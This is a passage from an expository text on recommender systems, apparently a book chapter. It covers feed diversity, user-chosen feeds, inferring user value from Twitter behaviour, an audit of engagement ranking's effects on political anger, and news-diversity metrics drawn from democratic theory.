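Any bonus for housing raises the scores of both housing stories together, so the feed switches from two stories of one kind to two of the other. In a real system the scores would differ slightly and a mixture would sometimes appear, but only by chance. The last rule works because a story's score depends on what is already in the feed. Outlet diversity in Des Moines is the same sort of problem, since no single article is diverse.

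Ideally, a system would score every possible feed and pick the best, but there are about 2.5 × 10²⁰ ways to choose ten posts from the 500 that Facebook's lightweight model selects. The system therefore has to take shortcuts, such as filling one place at a time and adjusting the scores of the remaining posts after each choice. Ratings of whole feeds would also be scarce, like the monthly judgements discussed earlier.

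The workshop's participants may have slightly overstated how far platforms ignored the problem. Facebook's last ranking pass, for instance, already prevented several videos from appearing in a row. But engineers write such rules, and the participants wanted systems that use feedback from users to learn what a good mix is. MySky, a feed for the social network Bluesky that Stray helped to build, still relies on rules, which lower the scores of repeated authors and topics. In a 2021 study that Cunningham and colleagues cite, YouTube engineers came closer to judging the whole of what a person sees. They aimed to reduce the amount of unhealthy content seen by the 5% of users most exposed to it. A feed full of diet videos, for example, could be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder, even though a single one may do most people no harm.

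### A choice of feeds

People will never agree on the right mix, so workshop participants also suggested that platforms let other organizations make feeds. A user who trusts the BBC might choose a feed it designed or apply its recommended settings, and a doctor might offer a feed of health information. Media pluralism, which usually means having many sources, would then also include having many ways of selecting from them.

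Running a modern recommender is expensive because it requires collecting and analysing every new post as it appears. In AT Protocol's *MySky*, Stray puts the cost for Bluesky at thousands of dollars a month. Outside designers also need a platform that allows custom feeds. Bluesky now has thousands of them, some made with tools such as Graze and SkyFeed that let people build a feed without running the whole system. Graze also lets curators sell sponsored posts, which gives them an income and presumably an incentive to seek engagement.

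MySky shows users each stage of its ranking process and lets them change it. According to DiResta and Kramer's *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (2026), the default settings draw 30% of candidate posts from accounts the user follows, 20% from posts those accounts liked, 25% from authors and topics the user has liked before, and 25% from popular posts. MySky then gives equal weight to predicted engagement and to how constructive a post is. The constructiveness score relies on classifiers from Google's Jigsaw, and it rises with reasoning, curiosity and respect and falls with scapegoating and toxicity, according to Tech and Social Cohesion's *Now You Can Choose a Constructive Feed* (2026). Users who distrust those judgements can give them less weight.

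MySky's makers reported more than 60,000 daily users in September 2026, a sizable audience for an independent feed but tiny beside Facebook's or YouTube's. That figure doesn't show how many people move the sliders. If MySky's users are like those of other feeds, most leave the settings alone and have only replaced a company's default with the one Stray and his colleagues chose.

The large platforms mostly offer less choice than this, often an engagement-ranked feed or a chronological one. In a 2020 experiment, a mostly chronological feed reduced time spent by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. Cunningham and colleagues report that it also raised the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. Chronological ranking gives the most exposure to whoever posts most often, and it removes the platform's quality checks along with its engagement predictions.

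Moehring, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Better Feeds*, call this a false choice. Their report came from a 16-member group convened by the Knight-Georgetown Institute, which included Stray and three of his co-authors from the 2024 paper, so it is not an independent check on that paper. They want platforms to offer several recommender systems, including at least one that aims for long-term value to the user, and to honour the preferences people set. In support of the second demand, they cite evidence that existing controls often have little or no effect on the feeds of the few people who use them.

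### The default feed

Workshop participants concluded that default settings had to account for goals other than engagement. Moehring and colleagues would make this compulsory for minors. A platform that didn't know what had long-term value for minors would have to give them an unpersonalized feed, which would reduce engagement and so encourage the platform to find out. They propose the same kind of default for adults, but only outside the United States, because American law on corporate speech might not allow it.

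They also want each platform to keep a group of users on an unchanged version of the product for at least a year, publish how those users compare with users of the new version, and let an outside auditor check the work. Without an audit, a company could neglect the unchanged version and make its new product look better.

Facebook's experience suggests why a year is needed. The company removed some of the quality terms from the ranking function for a random group of users, which mainly affected clickbait and pages full of advertisements. After a month these users were more active by most measures, with about 0.4% more posts viewed. After two years they were less active than everyone else. A team that judged the change after a month, already longer than the usual test of one or two weeks, would have concluded that clickbait was good for business. Most platforms don't keep such groups for longer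 than three months, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute, and small platforms can't easily spare the users.

Activity over two years is still a measure of behaviour, and people can use a product for years while wishing they used it less. Moehring and colleagues therefore also require the comparison to include surveys and measures of outcomes such as well-being.

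## Inferring what Twitter users value

Extra surveys and paid panels cost money, but Twitter already had a little explicit feedback in its logs because users could choose "See less often" when a notification recommended a tweet. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (2020), Smitha Milli, Luca Belli and Moritz Hardt used that feedback to estimate how strongly each other behaviour, such as a reply or a retweet, suggests that the user valued the tweet. The paper appeared online a month before the Partnership on AI workshop, and at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, in March 2021.

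Milli was a doctoral student in computer science at Berkeley and did the work as an intern at Twitter. They had already helped develop inverse reward design, the alignment method described earlier. According to Yale FDS, they have also received an AI fellowship from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research. Hardt, one of Milli's advisers, came from fairness research. He co-founded a workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning, according to the Simons Foundation, and was a paid consultant to Twitter. Belli, a Twitter employee, has a doctorate in mathematics and co-founded the company's team on machine-learning ethics, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute. Because Twitter paid or employed all three, they had access to data that outsiders could not get.

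The Partnership on AI put the paper next to *Inverse Reward Design* on its reading list. Both infer a hidden goal from imperfect evidence, which in this paper is users' behavior.

### Value as a hidden variable

Social scientists use measurement theory to measure things they cannot observe, such as quality of life or political ideology. They represent the thing as a hidden variable, state how it relates to what they can observe, and check whether the resulting measure behaves as it should.

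Milli, Belli and Hardt apply this to value. For each user and tweet, V is 1 if the user values the tweet and 0 if not. The quantity they want is

P(V = 1 | behaviours)

which is the probability that the user valued the tweet, given everything the user did with it. A platform could train its ranking system to predict this quantity instead of a sum with hand-picked weights.

Behaviour logs alone are not enough to infer V, because many patterns of hidden value would fit the same clicks. The method therefore needs an anchor, which is one behaviour whose meaning the designer fixes in advance. Milli, Belli and Hardt chose "See less often" and assumed that nobody uses it on a tweet they value. They rejected the favourite button (now the like) because people also use it to bookmark tweets or end conversations.

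A simplified example with invented numbers shows how an anchor works. Suppose people use the control only on unwanted tweets, and on 1% of those, whatever else they did with the tweet. Suppose they also use it on 0.1% of the tweets they share. Then

P(unwanted | shared) = P(see less often | shared) / P(see less often | unwanted) = 0.001 / 0.01 = 0.10

so 10% of shared tweets were unwanted. If people use the control on 0.4% of the tweets they click, the same calculation gives 40%. Sharing is therefore better evidence of value than clicking, and nobody had to choose a weight for either.

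A platform can't measure the 1% directly because it doesn't know which tweets are unwanted, so it has to assume how common they are. Milli, Belli and Hardt assumed that half of all tweets are unwanted. If people use the control on 0.5% of all tweets, the rate on unwanted tweets is then 1%. If only a fifth are unwanted, the rate is 2.5%, and the estimated share of unwanted tweets falls to 4% among shared tweets and 16% among clicked ones. They say the assumption doesn't matter greatly because it only rescales the results. In the simplified example it does leave the order of the behaviours unchanged, which is what a ranking needs. But the results can't be read as the actual share of tweets that people valued, because they depend on the assumption.

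### The network and its assumptions

The phrase "whatever else they did" is the least realistic part of the example, because people often click on a tweet to find out what it is before deciding they want fewer like it. If they use the control on 2% of the unwanted tweets they have clicked, while the average for all unwanted tweets is still 1%, the true share of clicked tweets that were unwanted is 0.4/2 = 20%, half of what the simple calculation gave.

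The paper's model is more general because it lets the rate depend on what the user did first. The model is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means the probability of the second depends directly on the first. Milli, Belli and Hardt drew one for notifications that Twitter's machine-learning system sent, such as news that several people had liked a tweet. Users usually got fewer than one such notification a day.

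A user could see the notification in a tab inside the app and click on it, or open it from the phone's home screen. Only then could the user favourite, retweet, quote or reply to the tweet, follow a link, watch a video or linger, so arrows run from clicking and opening to all of these behaviours. Arrows also run from value to every behaviour except looking at the tab, which people do for many other reasons. "See less often" has arrows from value, looking at the tab, clicking and opening.

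The calculation depends on three assumptions about the anchor:

- Whatever else the user did, the chance of choosing "See less often" is different for valued and unvalued tweets.
- The anchor has no arrows leading out of it, since it is usually the last thing a user does with a tweet.
- Once a user has chosen the control, it is equally strong evidence about value whether or not the user clicked first.

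The last assumption holds automatically if nobody ever uses the control on a tweet they value. The assumed zero rate of such use is therefore very important, but it is open to doubt because a person might value a notification and still want to see fewer like it.

Milli, Belli and Hardt began with three days of logs covering all interactions with these notifications. To estimate how often people click on notifications they value and on ones they don't, they compared notifications that Twitter had sent at random with ones that its algorithm had chosen. They assumed that users valued none of the random ones and half of the chosen ones. From this they worked out how often people use the control on unvalued tweets after each combination of seeing, clicking and opening. Those rates let them estimate how much each remaining behaviour indicates value.

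Here is the same procedure with invented numbers that match the earlier ones. Users click on 2% of random notifications and 5% of chosen ones. Out of a million chosen notifications, half are assumed to be unwanted, and users click on 2% of those, or 10,000. They click on 50,000 in all, so 20% of the clicked notifications were unwanted. If users chose "See less often" on 200 of the 50,000, the rate for clicked, unwanted notifications is 200/10,000 = 2%. If they retweeted 5,000 of the clicked tweets and chose "See less often" on 5 of those, then 5/0.02 = 250 of the retweeted tweets, or 5%, were unwanted.

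The 20% came from comparing click rates, before the control entered the calculation. The full model's figures for clicking and opening therefore depend almost entirely on the assumption that the algorithm gets extra clicks by choosing more valuable notifications. Milli, Belli and Hardt call this step a heuristic and warn that an algorithm optimized for clicks may gain them for other reasons. An error in this assumption would also affect estimates for other behaviors. If 20,000 of the clicked notifications were unwanted, the 2% rate would fall to 1% and the estimate for retweets would double to 10%.

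### What each behaviour indicated

The table gives the estimated probability that a user valued a tweet, given each behaviour. The middle column comes from a version of the network without the arrows from clicking and opening to the control.

| Behaviour | Without those arrows | Full model |
|---|---|---|
| Opting out of notifications | 0 | 0 |
| Clicking in the app | 0.316 | 0.652 |
| Opening from the home screen | 0.442 | 0.685 |
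| Staying active in the app afterwards | 0.157 | 0.719 |
| Watching a video | 0.254 | 0.772 |
| Lingering over 6 seconds | 0.264 | 0.802 |
| Following a link | 0.320 | 0.836 |
| Replying | 0.570 | 0.932 |
| Lingering over 12 seconds | 0.245 | 0.948 |
| Favouriting | 0.672 | 0.949 |
| Retweeting | 0.720 | 0.956 |
| Lingering over 20 seconds | 0.296 | 0.991 |
| Quoting | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Milli, Belli and Hardt also tried a simpler model, which assumed that the behaviours were related only through value. It gave negative probabilities for most of them. This can happen when users choose the control on, say, 1.5% of clicked tweets and the model puts the rate for unwanted tweets at 1%, which implies that 150% of clicked tweets were unwanted. The version in the middle column avoided most of the impossible values, but it put most behaviours below 0.5, implying that users usually did not value the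 tweets they interacted with in those ways. The researchers then found that people were more likely to use the control after clicking or opening, so they added the missing arrows.

The full model can also handle combinations that a weighted sum cannot. Staying active in the app gives a probability of 0.906 after a user opens a notification from the home screen, but only 0.641 after a click inside the app. The difference makes sense because a person who clicks inside the app was already using it. A weighted sum would add the same amount for staying active in both cases. The full model is also easy to refit as habits change, for instance after Twitter made videos play automatically, which presumably made watching one weaker evidence of interest.

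The researchers tested validity by checking whether these figures matched expectations, such as a favourite indicating more value than a click. The figures did match, but the researchers had revised the network after seeing earlier figures that did not, so the match is weak evidence. They recommended comparing the measure with survey answers and watching whether users complained or left once it was in use, but reported no results for either. They also left out engagement figures, arguing that engagement cannot validate a measure designed to differ from it. The paper shows that the method can run on a real platform, but not whether users would prefer the notifications it selects.

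Some of the figures look wrong. Quoting a tweet scores 1.000 in all three models, probably because nobody in the three days both quoted a tweet and chose "See less often". But people quote tweets to ridicule them. Replying scores 0.932, although the paper's first example of engagement without value is an angry reply. Lingering for more than 20 seconds scores higher than favouriting, but a summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute gives a reason to distrust this. Someone looking for a tutorial is better served by one clear video than by a series of confusing ones that take longer to watch.

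### What the anchor misses

Users rarely click "See less often", as with most user controls. If 5 of 5,000 retweets received it, the count could easily have been 2 or 8 by chance, which would change the estimated share of unwanted retweets from 5% to 2% or 8%. Twitter had enough data to reduce this problem for common behaviours, but less so for combinations of several behaviours.

More data would not correct the bias that arises if the people who use the control differ from everyone else. Frequent retweeters, for example, may know the app well and scroll past what they dislike. If they use the control half as often as others do, the model will find only half of their unwanted retweets. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long Term User Value* (2025) still considers it reasonable to extrapolate from the minority who state their preferences when nothing better is available, because at least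 some users supplied the information deliberately. That is a fair reason to prefer this approach to raw engagement, but it does not remove the bias.

The harder problem is that a tweet can avoid annoying someone without doing them any good. Milli, Belli and Hardt mention people who watch addictive videos out of temptation. They have little reason to choose "See less often" while watching, so the model will tend to count their viewing as valued. A user might also benefit from a correction to a false story they had shared, yet be annoyed enough to choose "See less often". Because V is either 0 or 1, the model also cannot distinguish a mildly amusing tweet from one that led to a job.

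The researchers accept part of this. They write that the anchor and the network determine what "value" means, so the designer is choosing a definition. They also write that platforms need richer channels for feedback for any measure based on behaviour to work. Milli later worked on such a channel, the CTRL-Rec system described earlier, in which users type what they want. The system can influence candidate generation as well as ranking.

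*Mend the Measurement Gap* (2026) extends the hidden-variable idea in a recommender for short videos. It uses several hidden factors for different aspects of preference and links each one only to the kinds of feedback that seem relevant. A separate part of the model accounts for features that distort the measurements. The paper reports gains on past data and in live use. Having several factors should help with the yes-or-no problem, but the model still infers them from feedback on the videos, and that feedback may not reveal the harm from videos people find hard to stop watching.

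### Asking users about their timelines

Milli, Micah Carroll, Anca Dragan and three others later asked users this question directly in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025). They compared the tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking selected with the latest tweets from accounts people followed. The study tested Twitter's main timeline, not the notification model. CHAI funded the work, which did not need Twitter's cooperation.

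In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that recorded the first ten tweets in their ranked timeline while hiding the page from view. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then rated these roughly twenty tweets in random order. They judged the author's emotions and their own, whether the tweet was political, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also reported whether the tweet was hostile to the author's opponents and how it made them feel about each side. Some people took part up to four times, giving 1,730 responses in total.

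The chronological list controls for whom people chose to follow, so differences between the two lists should come from the ranking. The effects below are in standard deviations, and a positive number means more in the ranked timeline:

| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets only |
|---|---|---|
| Anger that authors expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger that readers felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Whether readers wanted such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

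Tweets in the ranked timeline were also more partisan and more hostile to the other side (both +0.24), and they left readers with a lower opinion of their political opponents (−0.17). The researchers had expected the ranking to make people happier and less angry, reasoning that companies test their rankings for whether users come back. Readers felt slightly happier (+0.12), but also angrier, sadder and more anxious.

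These effects sound larger than they are, because the standard deviation here measures how much people's average timelines differ, and averages vary less than single tweets do. An essay version for the Knight First Amendment Institute gives percentages, which are easier to interpret. In the ranked timeline, 62% of political tweets expressed anger and 46% expressed hostility towards the other side, compared with 52% and 38% in the chronological timeline.

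When asked what they wanted, participants slightly preferred the ranked selection of tweets overall. For political tweets, however, the ranking selected ones they wanted less. Measuring time spent would not have revealed this problem, because Twitter's experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the ranked timeline.

### Ranking by what people say they want

Milli and colleagues then simulated a different feed. They scored each of the roughly twenty tweets 1 if the participant wanted to see such tweets, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the ten with the highest scores. This feed contained less anger, sadness and partisanship, and more happiness, than the one Twitter's ranking produced.

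The simulated feed was less partisan almost entirely because it showed fewer tweets by political opponents, and less hostile because it showed fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Opponents wrote 16% of the political tweets in Twitter's ranking, compared with 11% in the chronological timeline. The simulated feed made no significant difference to how readers felt about either side, relative to Twitter's ranking.

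Many tweets had equal scores, and the first version broke these ties at random. When the researchers instead broke them in favour of tweets without hostility, the feed had much less hostility and did not increase exposure to the reader's own side. It satisfied people's stated preferences just as well, because the change only affected the choice between tweets they had rated equally.

Milli and colleagues contrast their result for political groups with a study of Facebook by Agan and colleagues, who defined groups by race or religion. In that study, engagement ranking increased people's exposure to their own group and ranking by stated preference reduced it. One possible explanation is that people deliberately favour their own political side but not their own race or religion.

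The simulation used each participant's real answer about each tweet, whereas a platform would have to predict most answers, and earlier evidence suggests that such predictions are poor. But the simulation was seriously limited because it could choose only from about twenty tweets, roughly half of which engagement ranking had already selected. A platform could search thousands of candidates for civil tweets from the other side, which users might welcome.

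The same person also judged both a tweet's tone and whether they wanted to see it, which could bias the results because someone who dislikes a tweet may think its author sounds angrier. To check this, the researchers had GPT-4, a language model, judge the tweets as well, and the results were similar. That supports the findings about the tweets themselves, but GPT-4 could not check how readers felt.

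The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a 2020 national survey: 53% were aged 18 to 34, compared with 33%, and 56% were Democrats, compared with 43%. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) report in the preprint that they stopped at about 1,700 pairs of timelines instead of the planned 2,000 because they had underestimated the cost. The shortfall probably matters little for the large effects on anger, but it could matter more for the small overall preference for the ranked timeline.

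The audit cannot show lasting effects on anyone's politics. Guess and colleagues changed the feeds of Facebook and Instagram users for up to three months and found no significant effect on how people felt about the other party. But the audit may understate the long-term effects of ranking, because people follow accounts that the algorithm shows them and may learn to write the kind of tweets it promotes. Both would affect the chronological timeline used as the baseline.

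A platform might also worry about losing engagement. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment by Piccardi and colleagues in which moving hostile posts lower on Twitter did not reduce how often people liked and shared posts. A more recent experiment (Northwestern University, 2026) compared an engagement feed and a chronological feed with one that gave less prominence to toxic posts and constant posters, and more to constructive dialogue. The researchers analysed about 20 million posts over two months and surveyed participants every week. Their feed reduced exposure to toxic content, and people enjoyed the platform as much as before. Unlike the simulated Twitter feed, it did not depend on each user's stated preferences, so the researchers had to decide what people should see less of and justify that choice.

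## Diversity goals for news drawn from democratic theory

Theories of democracy are one way to justify showing people something other than what they would choose. Around 2019, media-law scholars, communication researchers and computer scientists, many of them at the University of Amsterdam, began using these theories to set goals for the systems that select news on publishers' own sites and apps. Unlike Twitter, a publisher controls what it publishes and usually has a journalistic mission against which it can judge its recommendations. It also knows less about its readers than Twitter does.

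### Four models of democracy

Helberger (2019), in *On the Democratic Role of News Recommenders*, started from the idea that the media in a democracy both inform citizens and provide a forum where people meet one another's ideas. Personalization can help inform citizens but damage the forum, because readers who each get the news they need may no longer have much news in common. How much this matters depends on what one expects of citizens.

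Liberal theories expect little of citizens, who need to know enough to vote and to hear about crises but may otherwise spend their time on cat videos if they freely choose to. A liberal recommender follows the reader's interests, lets her choose how news is ranked, protects her privacy and does not nudge her. Even a filter bubble can be useful, since someone who reads about a single subject may become an expert other people rely on.

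Participatory theories expect citizens to take an active part in public life and to put the common good first. A recommender based on these theories therefore promotes what people ought to know and represents the main political views in proportion to their place in society. It uses varied and sometimes emotional styles to draw in people who avoid politics, and might nudge a reader of celebrity news towards a political story. Helberger admitted that the line between educating and manipulating people is thin.

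Deliberative theories assume that people work out their views by comparing them with other people's. A deliberative recommender gives competing views equal space, however popular they are, and prioritizes calm, reasoned articles. It can also use data about a reader to find arguments that are new to her, whereas personalization usually aims to match a reader's existing interests.

Critical theorists object that calm debate tends to favour people who already have power. A critical recommender promotes marginalized voices and includes provocative material. Helberger only sketched this type and thought it unlikely to develop under normal market conditions, though civil-rights groups or public broadcasters might want one.

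She concluded that "there is no gold standard when it comes to democratic recommenders". Judging whether a filter bubble is harmful or a feed is diverse therefore requires first specifying what citizens need the news for.

### The Dagstuhl workshop

Helberger was one of five organizers of a workshop at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany from 24 to 29 November 2019. According to Schloss Dagstuhl's *Diversity, Fairness, and Data-Driven Personalization in (News) Recommender System*, the workshop brought together 22 researchers from computer science, communication, law and political science. After eight short talks and several group discussions, they drafted a manifesto.

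The manifesto, *Diversity in news recommendation*, called for more research, a safe harbour for academics who work with industry data, a larger role for public values in news recommenders, a framework for governing them, and a joint laboratory. None of the 22 participants listed a news company or a platform as their employer. The Partnership on AI workshop ten months later included people who ran recommenders.

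The workshop seems to have contributed only modestly to the metrics that followed. Helberger had already published her models. Three of the six people who then turned them into metrics had been at Dagstuhl, but their paper mentions a Dagstuhl workshop only as one example of where experts had discussed the subject. Two of the three, Helberger and the computer scientist Sanne Vrijenhoek, later helped write the 2022 synthesis by Stray and colleagues, which lists diversity among its values.

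### Five metrics

Computer scientists had usually measured diversity as the average difference between the items in a list, whether the items were films, songs or articles. By that measure, a recipe, a football result and a weather forecast make a very diverse list, although a voter would learn nothing about politics from it. Vrijenhoek, Möller and colleagues (2020), in *Recommenders with a mission*, proposed five metrics based on Helberger's models instead:

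- Calibration compares the topics in a person's recommendations with the topics she has read about before. It can also compare the complexity of the articles.
- Fragmentation compares the news stories that different people get, counting all articles about the same event as one story. It is 0 if everyone gets the same stories in the same order and 1 if nobody shares any.
- Activation compares the strength of emotion in the recommended articles with that in all the available ones.
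- Representation compares the mix of opinions in the recommendations with a target mix.
- Alternative voices compares how often the recommendations mention people from minority groups and from the majority, relative to how often all the available articles mention them.

Each theory wants a different set of results:

| | Liberal | Participatory | Deliberative | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match with the reader's usual topics | Close | Loose | – | – |
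| Match with the reader's preferred style or complexity | Close | Close | – | – |
| Fragmentation | High | Low | Low | Low |
| Activation | – | Medium | Low | High |
| Representation | – | In proportion | Equal | Inverse |
| Alternative voices | – | Medium | – | High |

(The paper's text asks for low fragmentation under the critical model, though its own summary table leaves that entry blank.)

The formula for alternative voices shows how such a metric works and what it can miss:

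(q⁺/p⁺) / (q⁻/p⁻)

Here q counts mentions in the recommendations, p counts mentions in all the available articles, and the plus and minus signs stand for minority and majority groups. Suppose that the available articles mention people from minorities 20 times and others 180 times, while the recommendations mention them 3 and 17 times. The score is (3/20)/(17/180) = 1.59. A score above 1 means that the recommender favours minority voices. (One sentence in the paper describes the scale the wrong way round.)

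Yet minorities account for only 15% of the mentions in these recommendations. If they are 30% of the population, they get half their share of mentions, but the feed still scores well because the newsroom wrote about them so rarely. Vrijenhoek and colleagues acknowledge that a recommender can't make up for a poor supply of articles. They also note that a mention may be hostile or come from someone else's point of view, so a story in which politicians complain about immigrants could raise the score.

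Activation has a similar weakness. It uses software to rate how positive or negative a text is, then ignores the direction, so joy and rage count equally. Twitter's engagement ranking selected angrier tweets, so it would probably have scored high on activation, which is the goal under the critical model. An evaluator would have to use the model's other targets, for marginalized voices and unpopular opinions, to distinguish Twitter's ranking from a recommender designed to follow the critical model.

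### Weighting by rank

The first versions of these metrics were hard to compare. Activation ran from −1 to 1, while calibration had no upper limit. Only fragmentation accounted for the order of the articles, although readers are much more likely to see the first than the tenth.

Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues (2022), in *RADio*, corrected both faults by rewriting all five metrics as comparisons between two distributions. Q describes the recommendations, for example the share that supports each side of an argument. P describes whatever the publisher wants to compare them with, such as all available articles, the reader's history or another reader's recommendations. The difference between them is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

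D = H((P + Q)/2) − ½H(P) − ½H(Q)

H is entropy, which is higher when a distribution is more even. RADio uses the square root of D, which is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. It accounts for order by giving the article in place r a weight of 1/r when it calculates Q.

Suppose 75% of the available articles about a proposed rent cap support it and 25% oppose it. A reader gets four of them, two from each side. The four places in the list have weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, which add up to 25/12. If the supporting articles take the first two places, their weighted share is 1.5/(25/12) = 0.72, and the opposing articles have the remaining 0.28.

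A deliberative publisher compares this with a target of 0.50 for each side. The average of the two distributions is 0.61 and 0.39, which has an entropy of 0.965. The target has an entropy of 1 and the recommendations 0.855, so D = 0.965 − 0.500 − 0.428 = 0.037, and its square root is 0.19. The table repeats the calculation for two other orders and for the participatory and critical targets (S is a supporting article and O an opposing one):

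| Order | Weighted share of support | Distance from 75/25 (participatory) | Distance from 50/50 (deliberative) | Distance from 25/75 (critical) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S, S, O, O | 0.72 | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.41 |
| S, O, O, S | 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| O, O, S, S | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.19 | 0.03 |

All three lists contain the same four articles, so a metric that ignored order would give them the same score. When the metric accounts for rank, a different list scores best under each theory.

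A drawback of the new method is that its scores don't show the direction of a difference. One list favours supporters and the other favours opponents, but both have a deliberative score of 0.19, because a divergence measures only the size of the difference. The original activation metric had a sign that showed whether a feed was more or less emotional than the available articles. With a divergence, a much calmer feed and a much angrier one can get the same score, so an editor has to look at the distributions to tell them apart.

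The weights are also an assumption. RADio uses 1/r because people read only a small fraction of the news on offer. Weights of 1/log₂(r + 1), which are common in search engines and fall more slowly, would reduce the supporting articles' share in the first list from 0.72 to 0.64. A publisher could check which weights fit its readers better by looking at how far down the page they click.

### What accuracy leaves undecided

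RADio was tested on six recommendation algorithms with the Microsoft News Dataset, a public collection of articles and clicks. *Building normative diversity into algorithmic news recommendations* (Vrijenhoek, 2026) later used the same data and shows why a publisher might want such a tool. One algorithm trained for that work favoured sport, while another almost always put an article about food or recipes in the top three. The Danish tabloid Ekstra Bladet noticed the same thing in its own recommenders. Models with similar data, targets and performance chose very different kinds of news.

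If two models predict clicks equally well but one fills the page with recipes, a publisher that looks only at accuracy leaves an editorial decision to chance. Diversity metrics at least make that decision visible. This benefit does not depend on the theories being right, since an editor who knows nothing about deliberative democracy can still see that sports stories dominate the front page.

The metrics were hard to use at first because they need a lot of information about each article, such as its topic, its tone and the people it mentions. Preparing this information made the original code slow and hard to reuse, according to the notes for *RADio-* (2024), a simplified version.

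### Who chooses the theory

Vrijenhoek and colleagues leave the choice of model to the media company. They say its managers and editors should discuss which model fits their mission, look up the matching metrics, and decide how much accuracy to give up for them. The company can also depart from the listed metrics. For example, a company that adopts the deliberative model might aim for a good balance of background articles and opinion pieces instead of equal space for every view, perhaps because that balance is easier to measure.

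This flexibility makes the method easy to adopt but weak as a constraint. A publisher that shows people more of what they already click on can call itself liberal, because its recommendations would match its readers' usual topics and its fragmentation would be high, as the liberal model requires. Helberger's liberal recommender also had to respect privacy, avoid manipulation and offer a choice of ranking methods, but none of the five metrics measures these. The recommender partly shapes readers' histories, because it chooses what they can click on. A liberal publisher may therefore score well on the metrics simply by ranking for engagement.

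Readers have no formal say in the choice either, which fits poorly with theories that value participation. Helberger cites the view that the community, not the newsroom, should be the final judge of journalism's value. She proposes openness about the editorial reasoning behind recommendations, so that the public can hold the media to account. This gives readers grounds for complaint, but much less power than voting gave participants in the food charity's algorithm.

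The range of theories is also disputed. *Algorithmic News Diversity and Democratic Theory* argues that research on news recommenders draws too heavily on liberal and deliberative thought, which focuses on resolving political disagreements rationally, and neglects agonism. Agonists regard conflict as a permanent and legitimate part of democracy. They might think that a page of measured articles, in equal numbers for each side, hides a real conflict. The critical model partly accommodates agonism by encouraging provocation, but it focuses mainly on people excluded from the debate.

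In practice, the people who build the system may decide by default. Vrijenhoek's thesis describes business departments pressing technical teams for quick results, with newsrooms hardly involved. She held workshops at Ekstra Bladet in which staff helped design metrics. A publisher can also start from its own editorial values without first choosing a theory. Lu, Dumitrache and Graus took this approach in *Beyond Optimizing for Clicks* (2020), which brought editorial values into the working recommender of FD Mediagroep, a Dutch news company.

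### Labelling opinions and people

No matter who chooses the target, the representation and alternative voices metrics depend on labels that are hard to get right. Software has to find the opinions in an article, decide what they are about and place them in relation to one another, which Vrijenhoek and colleagues call extremely complex even for humans. As a stopgap, they suggest identifying the politicians an article mentions and counting the parties they belong to. That will miss the opinions of economists, tenants and landlords, as well as those of politicians who disagree with their party.

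Labelling errors can make a feed look more balanced than it is. Suppose 90% of the articles in a feed support the rent cap, and software mislabels one in five articles on each side. The software will label 74% of the articles as supportive (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2), so a feed that is 40 percentage points from an equal split will appear to be only 24 points away. The publisher would need people to check a sample of the labels before trusting the score.

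Finer labels help only partly. *Assessing Viewpoint Diversity in Search Results Using Ranking Fairness Metrics* (2020), which had already combined Jensen–Shannon divergence with a discount for rank, used a seven-point viewpoint scale that captures how strongly an article takes a side. But this kind of divergence treats the seven points as unrelated categories, so replacing a strongly supportive article with a mildly supportive one can change the score as much as replacing it with a strongly opposed one.

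Labelling people is more troubling than labelling opinions. Researchers have tried to predict ethnicity and gender from names, but Vrijenhoek and colleagues found no method that covers every kind of minority or works consistently. Some of these methods recognize only two genders and so misclassify transgender people. A publisher that wanted to promote minority voices would need to keep records of people's ethnicity, religion or sexual orientation, possibly against their wishes. Vrijenhoek and colleagues insist that any such system disclose its criteria and be open to audit. Journalists could manually label the people they interview, with their consent, but this would not cover the archive or articles from news agencies.

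### From a diverse list to a changed reader

Helberger judged recommenders by their effects on people. A participatory recommender succeeds if it mobilizes every group in society, and a deliberative one if its readers become more open-minded. The metrics describe only the list of recommended articles, so Activation, for instance, has to assume that emotional articles stir readers and that stirred readers are more willing to act. Vrijenhoek and colleagues point out, however, that anger leads some people to withdraw.

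Two studies described earlier suggest that exposure alone may achieve little. Twitter's engagement ranking showed people more of their political opponents but left them thinking worse of those opponents, perhaps because the tweets were also more hostile. A representation score would count an insulting statement of a view the same as a fair one. The alternative rankings tested around the 2024 US election reduced dislike of the other party only slightly. Both studies concerned social media, and newspaper readers may respond differently to articles.

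Recent work on normative diversity (diversity judged by what democracy needs) has made it easier to produce a chosen mix of news. *D-RDW* (2025) tested a method that selects articles by following random paths through a network, with diversity targets built in. On EB-NeRD, a public dataset from Ekstra Bladet, the method got top scores on almost all the RADio metrics. Because the dataset mentions parties and emotions unevenly, the researchers counted a large divergence from the dataset as good. A participatory publisher, which wants to reflect the prevailing mix of views, would consider the same high representation score a failure.

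*Democratizing News Recommenders* (2025) applied the metrics at candidate generation. Working at this stage makes sense because re-ranking cannot restore a point of view that candidate generation has discarded. The paper measured the variety of frames (the angles from which articles present an issue) and left out the discount for rank. *Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations* (2025) also uses frames, so it does not need to sort every article into for and against.

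Tests on stored data can show that a system offers a different mix, but not whether people read it or what they think afterwards. To find out, a publisher would have to randomly assign readers to different rankings and ask them, some months later, how well they understand their opponents' arguments. *Informfully Recommenders* (2025) provides software for part of this. It includes all five RADio metrics and can send its recommendations to a web or mobile app, so researchers can both score a list and show it to readers.

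## A shared list of values and the conflicts within it

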